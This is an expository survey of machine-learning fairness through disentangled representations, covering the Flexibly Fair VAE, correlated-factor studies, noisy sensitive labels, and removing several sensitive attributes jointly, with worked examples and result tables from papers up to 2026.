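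MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [ I(best coordinate; c_k) − I(second-best coordinate; c_k) ] / H(c_k)

In the rotation example, the original code scores 1 on both measures and the rotated code scores 0, because each of its coordinates is equally informative about every factor. The total correlation would not show either result.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, points out that the disentanglement scores do not always agree. DCI Disentanglement and the MIG are one of the pairs that agree best.

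### Does disentanglement make predictions fairer?

Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, studied fairness using the same 12,600 models. They assumed that the target label y and the sensitive attribute a are independent factors that both affect x. The encoder is trained only on x, and the classifier only on the codes and y.

Their theorem shows that independence between y and the sensitive attribute does not guarantee demographic parity, even for a perfect classifier, meaning one that predicts each label with exactly its probability given x. Independence would guarantee demographic parity if the prediction always equalled y.

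The proof uses binary y and a, with x = min(y, a), so x is 1 only if both are 1. Suppose y and a are fair coin flips. When x = 1, y must be 1. When x = 0, y is 1 with probability 1/3. Everyone with a = 0 has x = 0, so the classifier predicts 1 for a third of them. Half of the people with a = 1 have x = 1, so the classifier predicts 1 for two thirds of everyone with a = 1. Δ_DP is therefore 0.33, although y = 1 equally often in both groups. This happens because x contains no information about y for people with a = 0, and no encoder can restore that information. Locatello and colleagues call this a worst case that a better representation may not fix.

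Disentanglement could help in less extreme cases. If y and a are independent, and one coordinate depends only on y and another only on a, the second contains no information about y, so the best classifier ignores it. If y and a were correlated, and the first coordinate captured y imperfectly, using the second would improve the prediction.

For the experiment, they let every possible pair of factors play the roles of y and a, and trained more than 90,000 classifiers on the codes, each with 10,000 labelled examples. They measured unfairness as

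unfairness(ŷ) = (1/|A|) Σ_a TV( p(ŷ), p(ŷ | a) )

Here |A| is the number of values the attribute can take, and TV (total variation) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The score compares each group with the whole population, so for a yes-or-no prediction and two groups of equal size, it is half of Δ_DP. The unconstrained bank with approval rates of 60% and 28% would score 0.16.

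Averaged over the prediction tasks for each representation, unfairness reached 15 to 25% on five of the seven datasets. With two equal groups and a yes-or-no decision, that would be a gap of 30 to 50 percentage points between the groups. But the representations differed widely, and the more disentangled ones tended to be fairer on every dataset. Of the six disentanglement scores, DCI Disentanglement correlated most strongly with fairness, followed by the MIG. Only Modularity showed no consistent relationship.

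More disentangled codes also gave more accurate predictions, which could explain the link between disentanglement and fairness. To test this, the researchers found the five models closest in accuracy to each model and subtracted their average scores from that model's disentanglement and unfairness scores. The correlations weakened but mostly remained. They disappeared for four of the six disentanglement scores on SmallNORB, a dataset of toys, including DCI Disentanglement and the MIG, and for two other scores on Shapes3D, a dataset of 3D scenes.

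The link with accuracy also offers a way to choose a model without sensitive labels. When the researchers picked the representation that gave the most accurate classifier for y, the classifier was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. This is promising, but it depends on y and a being independent. The bank's applicants repay at different rates in the two groups, so choosing the most accurate classifier would favour one that uses group membership.

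### What happens when the factors are correlated

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, dropped the assumption of independence. They trained 4,260 models on images from three datasets, in which they had made one pair of factors correlated by sampling it from

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp( −(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ² )

The constant α puts the two factors on the same scale. A small σ keeps the pair close to a straight line, so the factors are strongly correlated, while an infinite σ makes them independent. The models included 2,880 that used the same six unsupervised methods as the earlier studies.

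To measure how far a model mixed up two factors, the researchers linked every factor to the coordinates that helped predict it. They removed the links step by step, starting with the weakest. A pair's entanglement score is the highest cutoff for link strength at which shared coordinates still connect the two factors, so a higher score means more mixing.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Independent | Median of other pairs at σ = 0.2 |
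|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two movements of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect was large on Shapes3D and modest on the other two datasets. With strong correlations on Shapes3D, the models typically used one coordinate for the direction in which both factors increase together and another for departures from that line. Träuble and colleagues give body height and foot length as an example of a correlated pair in people. Such a model would have one coordinate for overall size and another for feet that are unusually long or short for the person's height. Deleting either coordinate would leave information about height in the code. They also proved that a model with independent latent variables can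 fit correlated data perfectly only if it mixes the factors.

Unfairness rose with the strength of the correlation when one factor of the correlated pair was the target and the other the sensitive attribute. The usual disentanglement scores average over all the factors and showed no clear trend as the correlation increased, so they did not reveal the problem. DCI Disentanglement did reveal it when the researchers computed the score for the correlated pair alone, but doing this in practice requires knowing which pair to check.

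*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons for caution about the scores, which it tested on artificial codes with known structure. When factors were correlated, DCI Disentanglement fell close to zero for codes that mixed the factors but had lost no information. It also rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 for mixed codes as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. The second problem probably matters little for the fairness study, which used 10 coordinates for the six factors of Shapes3D. Even with twice as many coordinates as factors, all the scores still distinguished mixed codes from separated ones.

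### Two remedies

Träuble and colleagues found two ways to separate the correlated factors. In the first, they took a trained model, identified the two coordinates that encoded the pair, and used labelled examples to fit a linear regression from those coordinates to the true factors. They then replaced the two coordinates with the predicted factors. With 100 labels, the entanglement score on Shapes3D fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it was only slightly lower, at 0.15. Linear regression can fail for factors without a natural order, such as colour. A small neural network trained with 1,000 labels reduced the score from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and viewing angle.

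The second remedy replaces labels with pairs of images that differ in exactly one factor, but the program isn't told which one. During training, it compares the two images' codes, finds the coordinate that differs most and makes the others equal. Models trained this way often had a perfect DCI score however strong the correlation was, and their unfairness dropped sharply, sometimes to zero.

The second remedy is harder to apply to people. Two video frames may differ only in the position of a robot arm, but a bank has no pairs of records that show the same applicant once as a man and once as a woman. Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that varying such attributes may be impossible. The first remedy is feasible but requires labels for the sensitive attribute.

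### Newer methods without labels

Some later methods do not assume that the factors are independent. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, require only that every combination of two coordinates' values can occur, even if rarely. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can stand on sand. Their penalty takes two coordinates at a time, forms every combination of their values in a batch, and measures the distance from the most isolated combination to the nearest real code. The method improved DCI Disentanglement by up to 61% over standard methods.

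Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, swap latent coordinates between two images and reward the model if the decoded mixture looks realistic. They reached a DCI score of 0.84 on Shapes3D, compared with 0.61 for β-TCVAE, but the factors in that dataset are independent.

The results of Roth and colleagues weaken the conclusion that unsupervised methods fail on correlated data, but they concern disentanglement and do not directly apply to fairness. A code's coordinates can be correlated even when every combination of their values is possible. If age and income each have their own coordinate, deleting the age coordinate does not remove what can be inferred about age from income.

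No large replication of the fairness study seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *α-TCVAE* (2024) again found that models with higher DCI scores were less unfair, but also reported a case where both measures gave unrealistic values. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) describes the fairness of unsupervised representations as still underexplored.

### The case for using labels

Even a perfectly disentangled code does not show which attribute each coordinate holds. Someone who wants to delete age must first find its coordinate, which takes at least some records with known ages. The same records can help to choose between training runs. Locatello reports in his thesis that labels for 0.01 to 0.5% of the data, even imprecise ones, were enough to train and identify disentangled models on seven datasets. If an organisation has to collect labels anyway, it makes sense to use them during training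 and decide in advance which coordinate will hold which attribute. However, labels do not remove the correlation between attribute and target that Louizos and colleagues warned about, and *CAD-VAE* (2025) describes the resulting trade-off between fairness and accuracy as inevitable.

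## One latent coordinate for each sensitive attribute: the Flexibly Fair VAE

The Flexibly Fair VAE of Creager and colleagues divides the latent code into a non-sensitive part z and a sensitive part b, with one coordinate b_j for each sensitive attribute a_j. It uses attribute labels during training to match each attribute to its coordinate.

### Three requirements

Deleting b_j removes the attribute a_j from the code only if the code meets three requirements:

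1. z is independent of every b_j.
2. The sensitive coordinates are independent of one another.
3. Each b_j has high mutual information with its own attribute a_j.

The first two make sure that no other part of the code duplicates b_j, but they do not determine what b_j contains. A FactorVAE could meet both with a b_j that describes the lighting in a photograph. The third requirement ties b_j to the attribute, and it also limits leakage. If b_j is independent of everything else in the code taken together, then

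I(rest of the code; a_j) ≤ H(a_j | b_j)

so the rest of the code can reveal at most the uncertainty about a_j that b_j leaves open. If b_j identified sex with 90% confidence in an evenly split population, z could contain up to 0.47 bits about sex. If b_j identified everyone's sex with certainty, z could contain none.

The requirements conflict when the attributes are correlated, because two coordinates that match their attributes perfectly are as dependent on each other as the attributes are.

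### Encoder and decoder

The encoder reads only the record x, which does not include the sensitive attributes, and produces the two parts separately:

q(z, b | x) = q(z | x) q(b | x)

The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of z, as in any VAE. It outputs one number per attribute for b and adds no noise. Creager and colleagues tried several ways of making b random, but none helped training or the later results. They used binary attributes, but noted that b could also hold attributes with several categories or continuous values.

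The decoder has to recover both the record and the attributes:

p(x, a | z, b) = p(x | z, b) p(a | b)

The first factor is a neural network that rebuilds x from both parts of the code. The second factor needs no network, because b_j already is the logit of a_j, meaning the logarithm of the odds that a_j = 1:

p(a_j = 1 | b_j) = σ(b_j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b_j))

When b_j is 0, the predicted probability that a_j = 1 is 50%; when b_j is 2, it is 88%, and when b_j is −2, it is 12%. Predicting a_j from b_j alone forces the information about a_j into that coordinate. If a classifier network read all of b, it could predict a person's sex from a combination of several coordinates, and deleting one of them would not remove the information.

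The prior is standard normal for z and uniform for b. For 64 by 64 pixel images, the encoder has four convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 128 units, and the decoder has the same layers in reverse.

### The objective

Training maximises

L = E[ log p(x | z, b) + α log p(a | b) ] − γ KL( q(z, b) ‖ q(z) ∏ q(b_j) ) − KL( q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b) )

The first term rewards good reconstruction. The second, weighted by α, rewards each b_j for predicting its own attribute. For a person with a_j = 1, the second term's gradient with respect to b_j is α(1 − σ(b_j)), which pushes b_j upwards. The gradient falls from 0.5α when b_j is 0 to about 0.02α when b_j is 4, so the push is weak once b_j is clearly positive.

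The third term penalises the total correlation between z and the sensitive coordinates, with weight γ. The fourth is the usual VAE penalty for departing from the prior. Because b is noiseless and has a uniform prior, this penalty is the same for every value of b, so in practice it affects only z.

On simple 2D shapes, Creager and colleagues tried values of α up to 1,000 and γ from 10 to 100. They probably tried such large values of α because the first two terms differ in scale. The reconstruction term adds up log-probabilities for 4,096 pixels, while knowing a balanced binary attribute for certain, instead of guessing, raises its log-probability by only 0.69 nats.

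A weakness of the design is that no term limits how much information b can store. Once b_j is far above zero for everyone with a_j = 1, its exact value hardly affects the second term, so the decoder could use that value for something else, such as the size of a shape. The total correlation penalty allows this as long as the extra information appears in b_j alone, in which case deleting b_j would also delete the size.

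### One training step

Each step uses a batch of 64 records.

1. The encoder computes b and the distribution of z for every record, and the program draws a z for each.
2. The program copies the codes and shuffles the copies across the batch. It moves each person's z as one block and shuffles every b_j separately.
3. The discriminator receives the 64 real and 64 shuffled codes and outputs D, the probability that a code is real. It takes one step to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log D over the real codes plus the average of −log(1 − D) over the shuffled ones.
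4. The encoder and decoder take one step to increase L. The average of log [D / (1 − D)] over the real codes serves as the estimate of total correlation.

The discriminator has five hidden layers of 1,000 units. On the 2D shapes, training ran for 300,000 steps and was stable with one discriminator step per encoder step and the same optimiser settings for both (Adam with a learning rate of 0.001). The discriminator did not scale well to CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, so Creager and colleagues replaced it there with the batch estimate from β-TCVAE.

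### What the objective leaves free

The program shuffles z as a block, so the discriminator cannot use correlations within z to tell real codes from shuffled ones. This suits data about people, in which factors such as income and savings tend to rise together. The mixing of correlated factors that Träuble and colleagues described does no harm inside z, because users keep or discard z as a whole. Only the ordinary VAE penalty, with a weight of 1, pulls the coordinates of z towards independence.

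The objective does not include the target label y. Users train a classifier for y later, on codes from the finished encoder. The drawback is that reconstruction determines what z retains, so z may omit details that y depends on but that contribute little to the reconstruction.

### Setting α or γ to zero

With α = 0, the model learns without attribute labels. Creager and colleagues regard β-VAE and FactorVAE as examples of this case, although FactorVAE fits only loosely because it also penalises dependence within z. To remove an attribute from either model, they had to find and delete the coordinate that correlated most with it.

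With γ = 0, the model resembles a label-conditioned VAE from Kingma and colleagues (2014), with the sensitive attributes as labels. Each b_j predicts its attribute, but z may also contain the same information. Only the VAE's KL penalty on z discourages this duplication, as in the Variational Fair Autoencoder before Louizos and colleagues added the MMD penalty.

To test the effect of α, Creager and colleagues trained models with different values of α on images of 2D shapes in which shape and horizontal position were correlated. They then trained one classifier to predict shape from b_j, the coordinate assigned to it, and another to predict shape from the rest of the code. As α rose, the first classifier improved, as expected, but the second got worse, so stronger label supervision also improved the separation between b_j and the rest of the code.

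A plausible explanation is that the encoder can lower the total correlation by removing the information about shape from either z or b_j, and a large α heavily penalises removing it from b_j. The bound on leakage supports this, since a more accurate b_j leaves less uncertainty about the attribute that z could reduce.

The researchers compared the second classifier with one that was given the true values of the other five factors of each image, including position, but not the shape. At α = 0, the second classifier, which used the code as input, was already slightly worse than this reference, and it fell further behind as α increased. Either the code had lost some information about position, or the classifier did not extract all the information in the code.

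The Mutual Information Gap, measured on a balanced version of the dataset, also rose with α. Increasing γ improved the score when α was at least 300 but worsened it when α was low, probably because training became unstable. The best scores occurred when γ was roughly a seventh of α.

More recent work with a different kind of model also supports giving sensitive information its own part of the latent code. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) trains an ordinary classifier and uses a learned mask to assign each latent coordinate to a fair part or a sensitive part. An HSIC penalty makes the fair part less dependent on the sensitive attribute and the sensitive part more dependent on it. On CelebA, with attractiveness as the target label and sex as the sensitive attribute, Δ_DP was 52.8 percentage points without any fairness measure. Penalising the whole code, with no sensitive part,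 reduced it to 26.6. Adding the mask reduced it to 22.2, and actively moving sensitive information into the sensitive part reduced it to 18.3. Prediction quality was about the same in these three cases.

### Missing and wrong attribute labels

Since the encoder takes only x as input, a lender that uses a trained Flexibly Fair VAE doesn't have to ask applicants about their ethnicity. Creager and colleagues consider this an advantage because practical and legal restrictions often make such data hard to collect. However, training the model still requires records that include the sensitive attributes.

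A record with no label for a_j can still be useful in training. Only the second term of the objective uses the label, so the program can omit that term for the record and compute the other three. Creager and colleagues did not test this, but *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) suggests it could work. In that study, adding a simple supervised term for a few labelled examples worked better than using the same labels to choose among unsupervised models. The approach also worked when some factors had no labels.

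Shkabrii and colleagues measured the effect of faulty labels on fairness. They deleted or flipped a share of the sex labels in CelebA and left all other settings unchanged. This is the resulting Δ_DP in percentage points, compared with 18.3 for complete and correct labels and 52.8 for no fairness measure:

| Share of labels affected | Labels missing | Labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.8 | 28.3 |
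| 30% | 28.0 | 53.1 |
| 50% | 36.7 | 54.0 |
| 70% | 46.5 | not tested |

The benefit shrank gradually as labels went missing, but disappeared when 30% of labels were wrong. This may be partly because wrong labels weaken the penalty. Flipping a share p of binary labels at random multiplies every covariance with the attribute by 1 − 2p. HSIC is a squared measure, so it is multiplied by (1 − 2p)², which is 0.64 for 10% errors and 0.16 for 30%. A larger penalty weight might therefore have recovered some of the benefit.

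Random errors would affect the Flexibly Fair VAE somewhat differently. For people whose sex is obvious from x, the best value of b_j is ln((1 − p)/p) in one group and its negative in the other. These values are ±2.2 with 10% errors and ±0.85 with 30%, so b_j can still separate the groups completely. But the reward for separating them falls from 0.69 nats per person to 0.37 with 10% errors and 0.08 with 30%, and α would have to be much larger to compensate.

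Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because b_j then encodes the pattern. Creager and colleagues used Male, Eyeglasses and Chubby as the sensitive attributes in their CelebA experiment. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two people labelled the same 1,000 images and disagreed on 3 for Eyeglasses, 23 for Male and 110 for Chubby. CelebA also contains many duplicate photographs. In 159 of 5,068 duplicate pairs, the two copies had different labels for Chubby, although only about 7% of those faces were labelled Chubby. A coordinate trained on the Chubby labels captures the labellers' impressions, which may have little to do with a person's weight.

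Faulty labels also distort the evaluation. Suppose a share r₁ of the people recorded in group 1 really belong to group 0, and a share r₀ of those recorded in group 0 really belong to group 1. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, showed that if the errors are random within each group,

measured Δ_DP = (1 − r₀ − r₁) × true Δ_DP

With error rates of 10% and 20%, a true gap of 30 percentage points is measured as 21. The proposed remedy is to set a stricter target, so that someone who wants a true gap of at most 10 points requires a measured gap of at most 7. Existing methods can estimate the two error rates from the faulty data. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025), which compares how well a model ranks people in different groups, also found that standard methods became less fair as more group labels were flipped.

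### Inferring the missing attributes

Another option is to infer the missing attributes from the rest of the record. *Towards Fairness with Limited Demographics via Disentangled Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a variational autoencoder called FDVAE. Like the Flexibly Fair VAE, it splits the latent code into sensitive and non-sensitive parts, but it uses the sensitive part to estimate the attribute of people who did not disclose it. To keep the parts independent, it penalises their maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation between any function of one part and any function of the other.

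The estimates then enter a fairness penalty as probabilities. Someone with a 70% chance of being a woman counts as 0.7 of a person in the women's average and 0.3 in the men's. The model could shrink the gap between the two averages by changing its estimates of who belongs to which group, so Wang and colleagues block the penalty's gradient from reaching the network that infers the attribute.

The FDVAE experiments used Adult, CelebA and COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, with gender as the only sensitive attribute. The milder setting hid the gender of 20% of the favoured group and 10% of the other group, and the harder one doubled both shares. FDVAE had the smallest Δ_DP on all three datasets, for example 0.068 on Adult, compared with 0.084 for the next best method. But the competing methods are designed to work without sensitive labels, while FDVAE could use most of them. The comparison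 therefore does not show whether inferring the missing labels works better than leaving them out.

The inferred labels were not very accurate either. FDVAE inferred the hidden gender correctly in 62 to 70% of cases, about 4 to 7 percentage points more than a version without the independence penalty. The favoured group's labels were hidden twice as often as the other group's, so if the groups were equally large, always guessing "favoured" would be right in 67% of cases. The real groups differ in size, which changes that figure, but FDVAE is at best slightly more accurate than guessing this way.

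Other data make the task much easier. *FairLLaVA* (2026), a fairness method for AI assistants that interpret medical images, reports results for existing software that predicts a patient's sex and age from a chest X-ray. Given a random patient of each sex, the software ranked the pair correctly 95% of the time on one dataset and 98% on another, neither of which it had been trained on. Its age estimates were off by six to seven years on average.

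People who withhold an attribute may also differ from those who disclose it. Wang and colleagues give the example of patients who do not state their race because they have experienced discrimination in healthcare. A model trained on the patients who did state it may then be least accurate for the people it is meant to protect.

In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, Creager (2023) calls the need for demographic labels "somewhat onerous". He considers the method hard to apply to the pre-training of large models because nobody has such labels for data on that scale. Shkabrii and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the large model unchanged and training only a small additional layer on labelled data. They did this with three pre-trained image models, using one target label to learn the fair part and then predicting a different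 one, age, from it. Δ_DP between men and women fell from 21–24 percentage points to 9–12. The Flexibly Fair VAE could presumably also use a pre-trained model's output as its x, so that only a much smaller dataset would need attribute labels.

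## Removing several sensitive attributes together

A trained Flexibly Fair VAE turns each record into a code made up of z and one coordinate b_j for each sensitive attribute. A lender whose decision must ignore sex and age deletes the coordinates for those attributes and trains a classifier on the rest. Another lender can delete a different set from the same codes, so with three attributes, a single encoder covers all seven combinations that could be deleted.

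Creager and colleagues also let users replace a coordinate b_j with independent noise. One way is to shuffle its values across people. The code stays the same length, so a classifier built for full codes can still take it as input, although the classifier will make more mistakes if it relied on b_j.

The same step works for combinations of attributes. If a prediction should not depend on whether someone is a woman over 60, the user removes the coordinates for both sex and age. Removing both also keeps the prediction from depending on whether someone is a woman or over 60, because the same two attributes define that group.

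### Parity for each attribute is not enough

The bank that lent only to young men and older women showed no gap for sex or age, even though young women and older men got no loans. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe the same pattern for race and gender, with a classifier that accepts only black men and white women.

In symbols, a₁ and a₂ are fair coins and ŷ is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the two differ. Then

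I(ŷ; a₁) = 0, I(ŷ; a₂) = 0, but I(ŷ; a₁, a₂) = 1 bit

Equal opportunity does not help here. If the true label is another independent coin flip, the same acceptance rates hold among people with y = 1, so each attribute again shows no gap.

Subgroup fairness is the stricter requirement that predictions have the same distribution in every subgroup. Kearns and colleagues use a relaxed version, in which each subgroup's difference from the overall acceptance rate, multiplied by its share of the population, must stay below a limit γ. A difference of 50 percentage points in a subgroup with 1% of the population therefore counts as much as a difference of one point in a subgroup with half of the population. They found that standard machine learning methods can violate subgroup fairness on real data.

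A latent code can have the same problem. Suppose b₁ and b₂ are fair coins that match their attributes perfectly, and z is their exclusive-or. An audit that tests each attribute separately will find that z predicts neither a₁ nor a₂ better than chance. But after a user deletes both sensitive coordinates, z still shows whether the two attributes differ, and a classifier can reproduce the example exactly. An audit therefore has to test whether z predicts the combination. The model's total correlation penalty detects this dependence, as in the earlier coin-flip example.

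### When removal gives parity for combinations

Let S be the set of attributes to remove. Write a_S for these attributes, b_S for their coordinates, and r for the remaining code, which consists of z and any sensitive coordinates the user keeps. Removal gives parity for every combination of the attributes in S under two conditions:

1. r is independent of all the coordinates in b_S taken together, so I(r; b_S) = 0.
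2. b_S holds everything the code knows about a_S. For someone who already has b_S, r adds nothing, so I(r; a_S | b_S) = 0.

The proof takes one line:

I(r; a_S) ≤ I(r; a_S, b_S) = I(r; b_S) + I(r; a_S | b_S) = 0

The inequality holds because r cannot carry less information about a_S and b_S together than about a_S alone. The equality splits that information into what r reveals about b_S and what it reveals about a_S once b_S is known. Since r is jointly independent of the attributes in a_S, every classifier that uses only r has the same distribution of predictions in every subgroup those attributes define. Parity therefore also holds for larger groups made up of these subgroups, such as everyone who is a woman or over 60. Replacing b_S with independent noise gives the same result.

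A single penalty on the total correlation between the parts can enforce the first condition for every choice of S. If the total correlation is zero, any set of parts is independent of all the others. A user can therefore wait until after training to choose which attributes to remove.

The second condition has to hold separately for each choice of coordinates to delete. Suppose b₁ and b₂ together determine a person's sex, but neither does so alone. Deleting both removes the information about sex, but deleting only b₁ leaves some of it in b₂. The second condition holds for every choice if each b_j determines its own attribute exactly, but then the first condition holds only if the attributes are independent.

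In practice both quantities will be small but not zero, and their sum limits how much r can reveal. This limit protects large subgroups better than small ones, because a code that identified every member of a subgroup making up 0.1% of the population would carry only 0.011 bits about membership in it.

### Why an informative coordinate can still fail

The requirement that b_j have high mutual information with a_j is weaker than the second condition. Suppose a record lists people as disabled if they have impaired sight or impaired hearing. One coordinate, b, indicates impaired sight and the remaining code, r, indicates impaired hearing. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both be independent fair coins, so that

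a = b or r

Three quarters of people then have a = 1, and the uncertainty about a is 0.81 bits. The coordinate b is independent of r and informative about a, removing 0.31 of those bits. But after a user deletes b, r still carries 0.31 bits of information about a. A classifier that outputs r accepts two thirds of the people with a = 1 and none of the others, so Δ_DP is 0.67.

The second condition fails because r determines a whenever b is 0. This happens for half of the people, so I(r; a | b) is 0.5 bits. The reward for predicting a from b pushes the encoder away from this arrangement, because b would hold all 0.81 bits of information about a if it were equal to a.

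However, b_S does not have to predict the attributes perfectly. It only has to predict them as well as the whole code does, since

I(r; a_S | b_S) = I(whole code; a_S) − I(b_S; a_S)

If the code contains no information about a person's age, neither does r. Based on the formula, one can also test whether deleting b_S is enough by training one classifier to predict all the attributes in S from b_S and another to predict them from the whole code. If the second does better, the rest of the code contains information about those attributes that deleting b_S will not remove.

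### The Flexibly Fair VAE's results

Creager and colleagues tested removal on three datasets. They froze the trained encoder, deleted the coordinates for an attribute or combination, and trained a small neural network to predict a label not used to train the encoder. For β-VAE and FactorVAE, they deleted the coordinate most correlated with the attribute, or the two most correlated coordinates for a combination. They repeated this with many penalty settings and plotted the best accuracy each model reached at each level of Δ_DP. For a combination, Δ_DP compares that subgroup with everyone else.

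**DSpritesUnfair** is a set of simple 2D shapes in which shape and horizontal position are correlated. (Creager and colleagues describe the correlation as positive, but their sampling formula produces a negative one. This hardly matters, because Δ_DP ignores the sign.) The label was whether the shape was on the left or the right, and the sensitive attributes were shape and size, each reduced to two values.

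Size is unrelated to position in these images, and every model achieved high accuracy with a low Δ_DP when size was the sensitive attribute. When shape was the sensitive attribute, the Flexibly Fair VAE reduced Δ_DP almost to zero with very little loss of accuracy, while none of the other models could reduce it by more than about 0.05. Those models included the version with γ = 0, which uses the same attribute labels but has no independence penalty, so the labels alone were not enough to achieve the larger reduction. For "shape and size" and "shape or size", the Flexibly Fair VAE matched or beat the other models at almost every level of Δ_DP.

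Communities and Crime, the dataset of American communities described earlier, has about 120 statistics for each neighbourhood. The label was the rate of violent crime. The three sensitive attributes were the percentage of black residents, the average income of black residents, and the percentage of residents who do not speak English well. These attributes are somewhat correlated, so the model could not fully meet its requirements.

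The Flexibly Fair VAE was generally more accurate than the other models, but it did not have the best trade-off for every combination of sensitive attributes. Creager and colleagues think it was more accurate because it was trained with attribute labels, unlike β-VAE and FactorVAE. FactorVAE tended to do best of the other models, which suggests that independence between coordinates helps even without labels.

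In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the label was whether the person wore heavy makeup. Creager and colleagues chose Chubby, Eyeglasses and Male as the sensitive attributes because these three are only weakly related to one another but strongly related to other attributes. They reported results for each of the three attributes and for 12 subgroups defined by two attributes, since each of the three pairs has four combinations of values. They left out subgroups defined by all three attributes.

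β-VAE was the only competitor here, and neither model was better throughout. For men without glasses, the Flexibly Fair VAE was more accurate at every level of Δ_DP. For people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses, it found no solution with a low Δ_DP.

The difference between these two subgroups may come from the coordinate that remains. For men without glasses, the user deletes the coordinates for Male and Eyeglasses. For people with neither glasses nor the label Chubby, the user deletes the coordinates for Chubby and Eyeglasses and keeps the one for Male, which is a strong clue to makeup. If men in the dataset are more likely to wear glasses or to have the label Chubby, this second subgroup contains a larger share of women than the rest of the dataset, and a classifier that uses the Male coordinate will treat it differently.

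Creager and colleagues conclude that no model performed robustly across all subgroups on the real datasets. The strongest evidence for removing several attributes together therefore comes from artificial images in which the two sensitive attributes were independent of each other.

### Random samples and encoder means

On CelebA, classifiers trained on the encoder's means were more accurate but much less fair, as measured by Δ_DP, than classifiers trained on random samples from the encoder. Drawing one sample per image and reusing it caused overfitting, so Creager and colleagues drew new samples for every training batch.

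As with the unsupervised models, noise in the samples can hide information that is present in the means. Suppose a coordinate of z has a mean of 0.1 for every man and −0.1 for every woman, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier can predict a person's sex with 54% accuracy from a single sample, but with 100% accuracy from the mean.

The noise also means that the same applicant can receive different codes on different days, and perhaps different decisions. Anyone who can request many samples for one person can average the noise away. In this example, the average of 100 samples would reveal the person's sex with 84% accuracy.

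### Methods from 2026

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) write in *Redefining Fairness* that existing studies typically assume a single, predefined sensitive attribute. They propose a measure that combines fairness and accuracy when there are several.

Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, represent age, sex and ethnicity in one shared attribute space. A single encoder reads the X-ray, and two small networks turn its output into a disease code and an attribute code. Disease labels train the first code, and labels for the three attributes train the second. One penalty reduces correlations between the two codes among patients with the same diagnosis. Another makes patients who are close together in one code less likely to be close together in the other. A further term draws together the disease codes of similar patients from different demographic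 groups. The diagnosis uses only the disease code.

Sun and colleagues tested four diagnostic tasks on 34,809 X-rays and compared the eight subgroups formed by combining two age groups, two sexes and two ethnic categories. Averaged over the tasks, the equalised-odds gap fell from 15.4 percentage points for an ordinary model to 10.9 for theirs. The AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, fell only from 83.8% to 83.4%.

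Separate codes alone did not produce this improvement. With attribute labels but no penalties or alignment, the gap was 16.7 points, larger than for the ordinary model. With everything except the two independence penalties, it was 17.7 points. Even the full method left a good deal of demographic information in the disease code. A new classifier could predict sex from it with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for the ordinary model.

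The shared attribute space is also less flexible. A hospital that wants to ignore ethnicity but keep age, which affects the risk of many diseases, cannot delete one without the other and would have to retrain the model.

*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) works without a variational autoencoder. It converts a network's internal code into random cosine features, like those Louizos and colleagues used for their MMD penalty. In its simplest version, it then computes each group's average features and removes every direction in which these averages differ.

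The exclusive-or example shows why it matters whether such a method treats the attributes jointly. Suppose one feature is 1 when a₁ and a₂ differ and 0 when they match. Its average is 0.5 for both values of a₁ and of a₂, so a method that removes one attribute at a time finds nothing to remove. But the averages in the four subgroups are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so a method that compares the subgroups would find the direction.

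Mogharabin and colleagues tested both approaches on predicting deaths in intensive care from hospital records in the MIMIC-IV database, with gender, race and age as the sensitive attributes. Their gap score averages the differences between the best-off and worst-off groups in positive prediction rate, true positive rate, equalised odds and accuracy. In this table, all figures are percentages or percentage points, and KINDER was trained together with its classifier.

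| Test | Model | Accuracy | Race gap | Subgroup gap | Accuracy in worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Unmodified | 91.9 | 23.2 | 46.6 | 65.8 |
| Main test | KINDER, joint | 92.0 | 15.4 | 44.8 | 68.7 |
| Separate test | KINDER, one attribute at a time | 92 | 31 | 44 | 69 |
| Average of three runs | Unmodified | 92.0 | 20.6 | 70.8 | 50.0 |
| Average of three runs | KINDER | 92.1 | 22.1 | 72.2 | 50.0 |

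Removing the attributes together left a much smaller race gap than removing them one at a time, but about the same subgroup gap. Mogharabin and colleagues list a different base network for the one-at-a-time test, although the unmodified model's figures are the same after rounding. More worryingly, in the average of three runs, KINDER's advantage on race and on subgroups disappeared, and the unmodified model's subgroup gap was 24 points larger than in the main test. These data therefore do not show that joint removal makes predictions fairer for subgroups.

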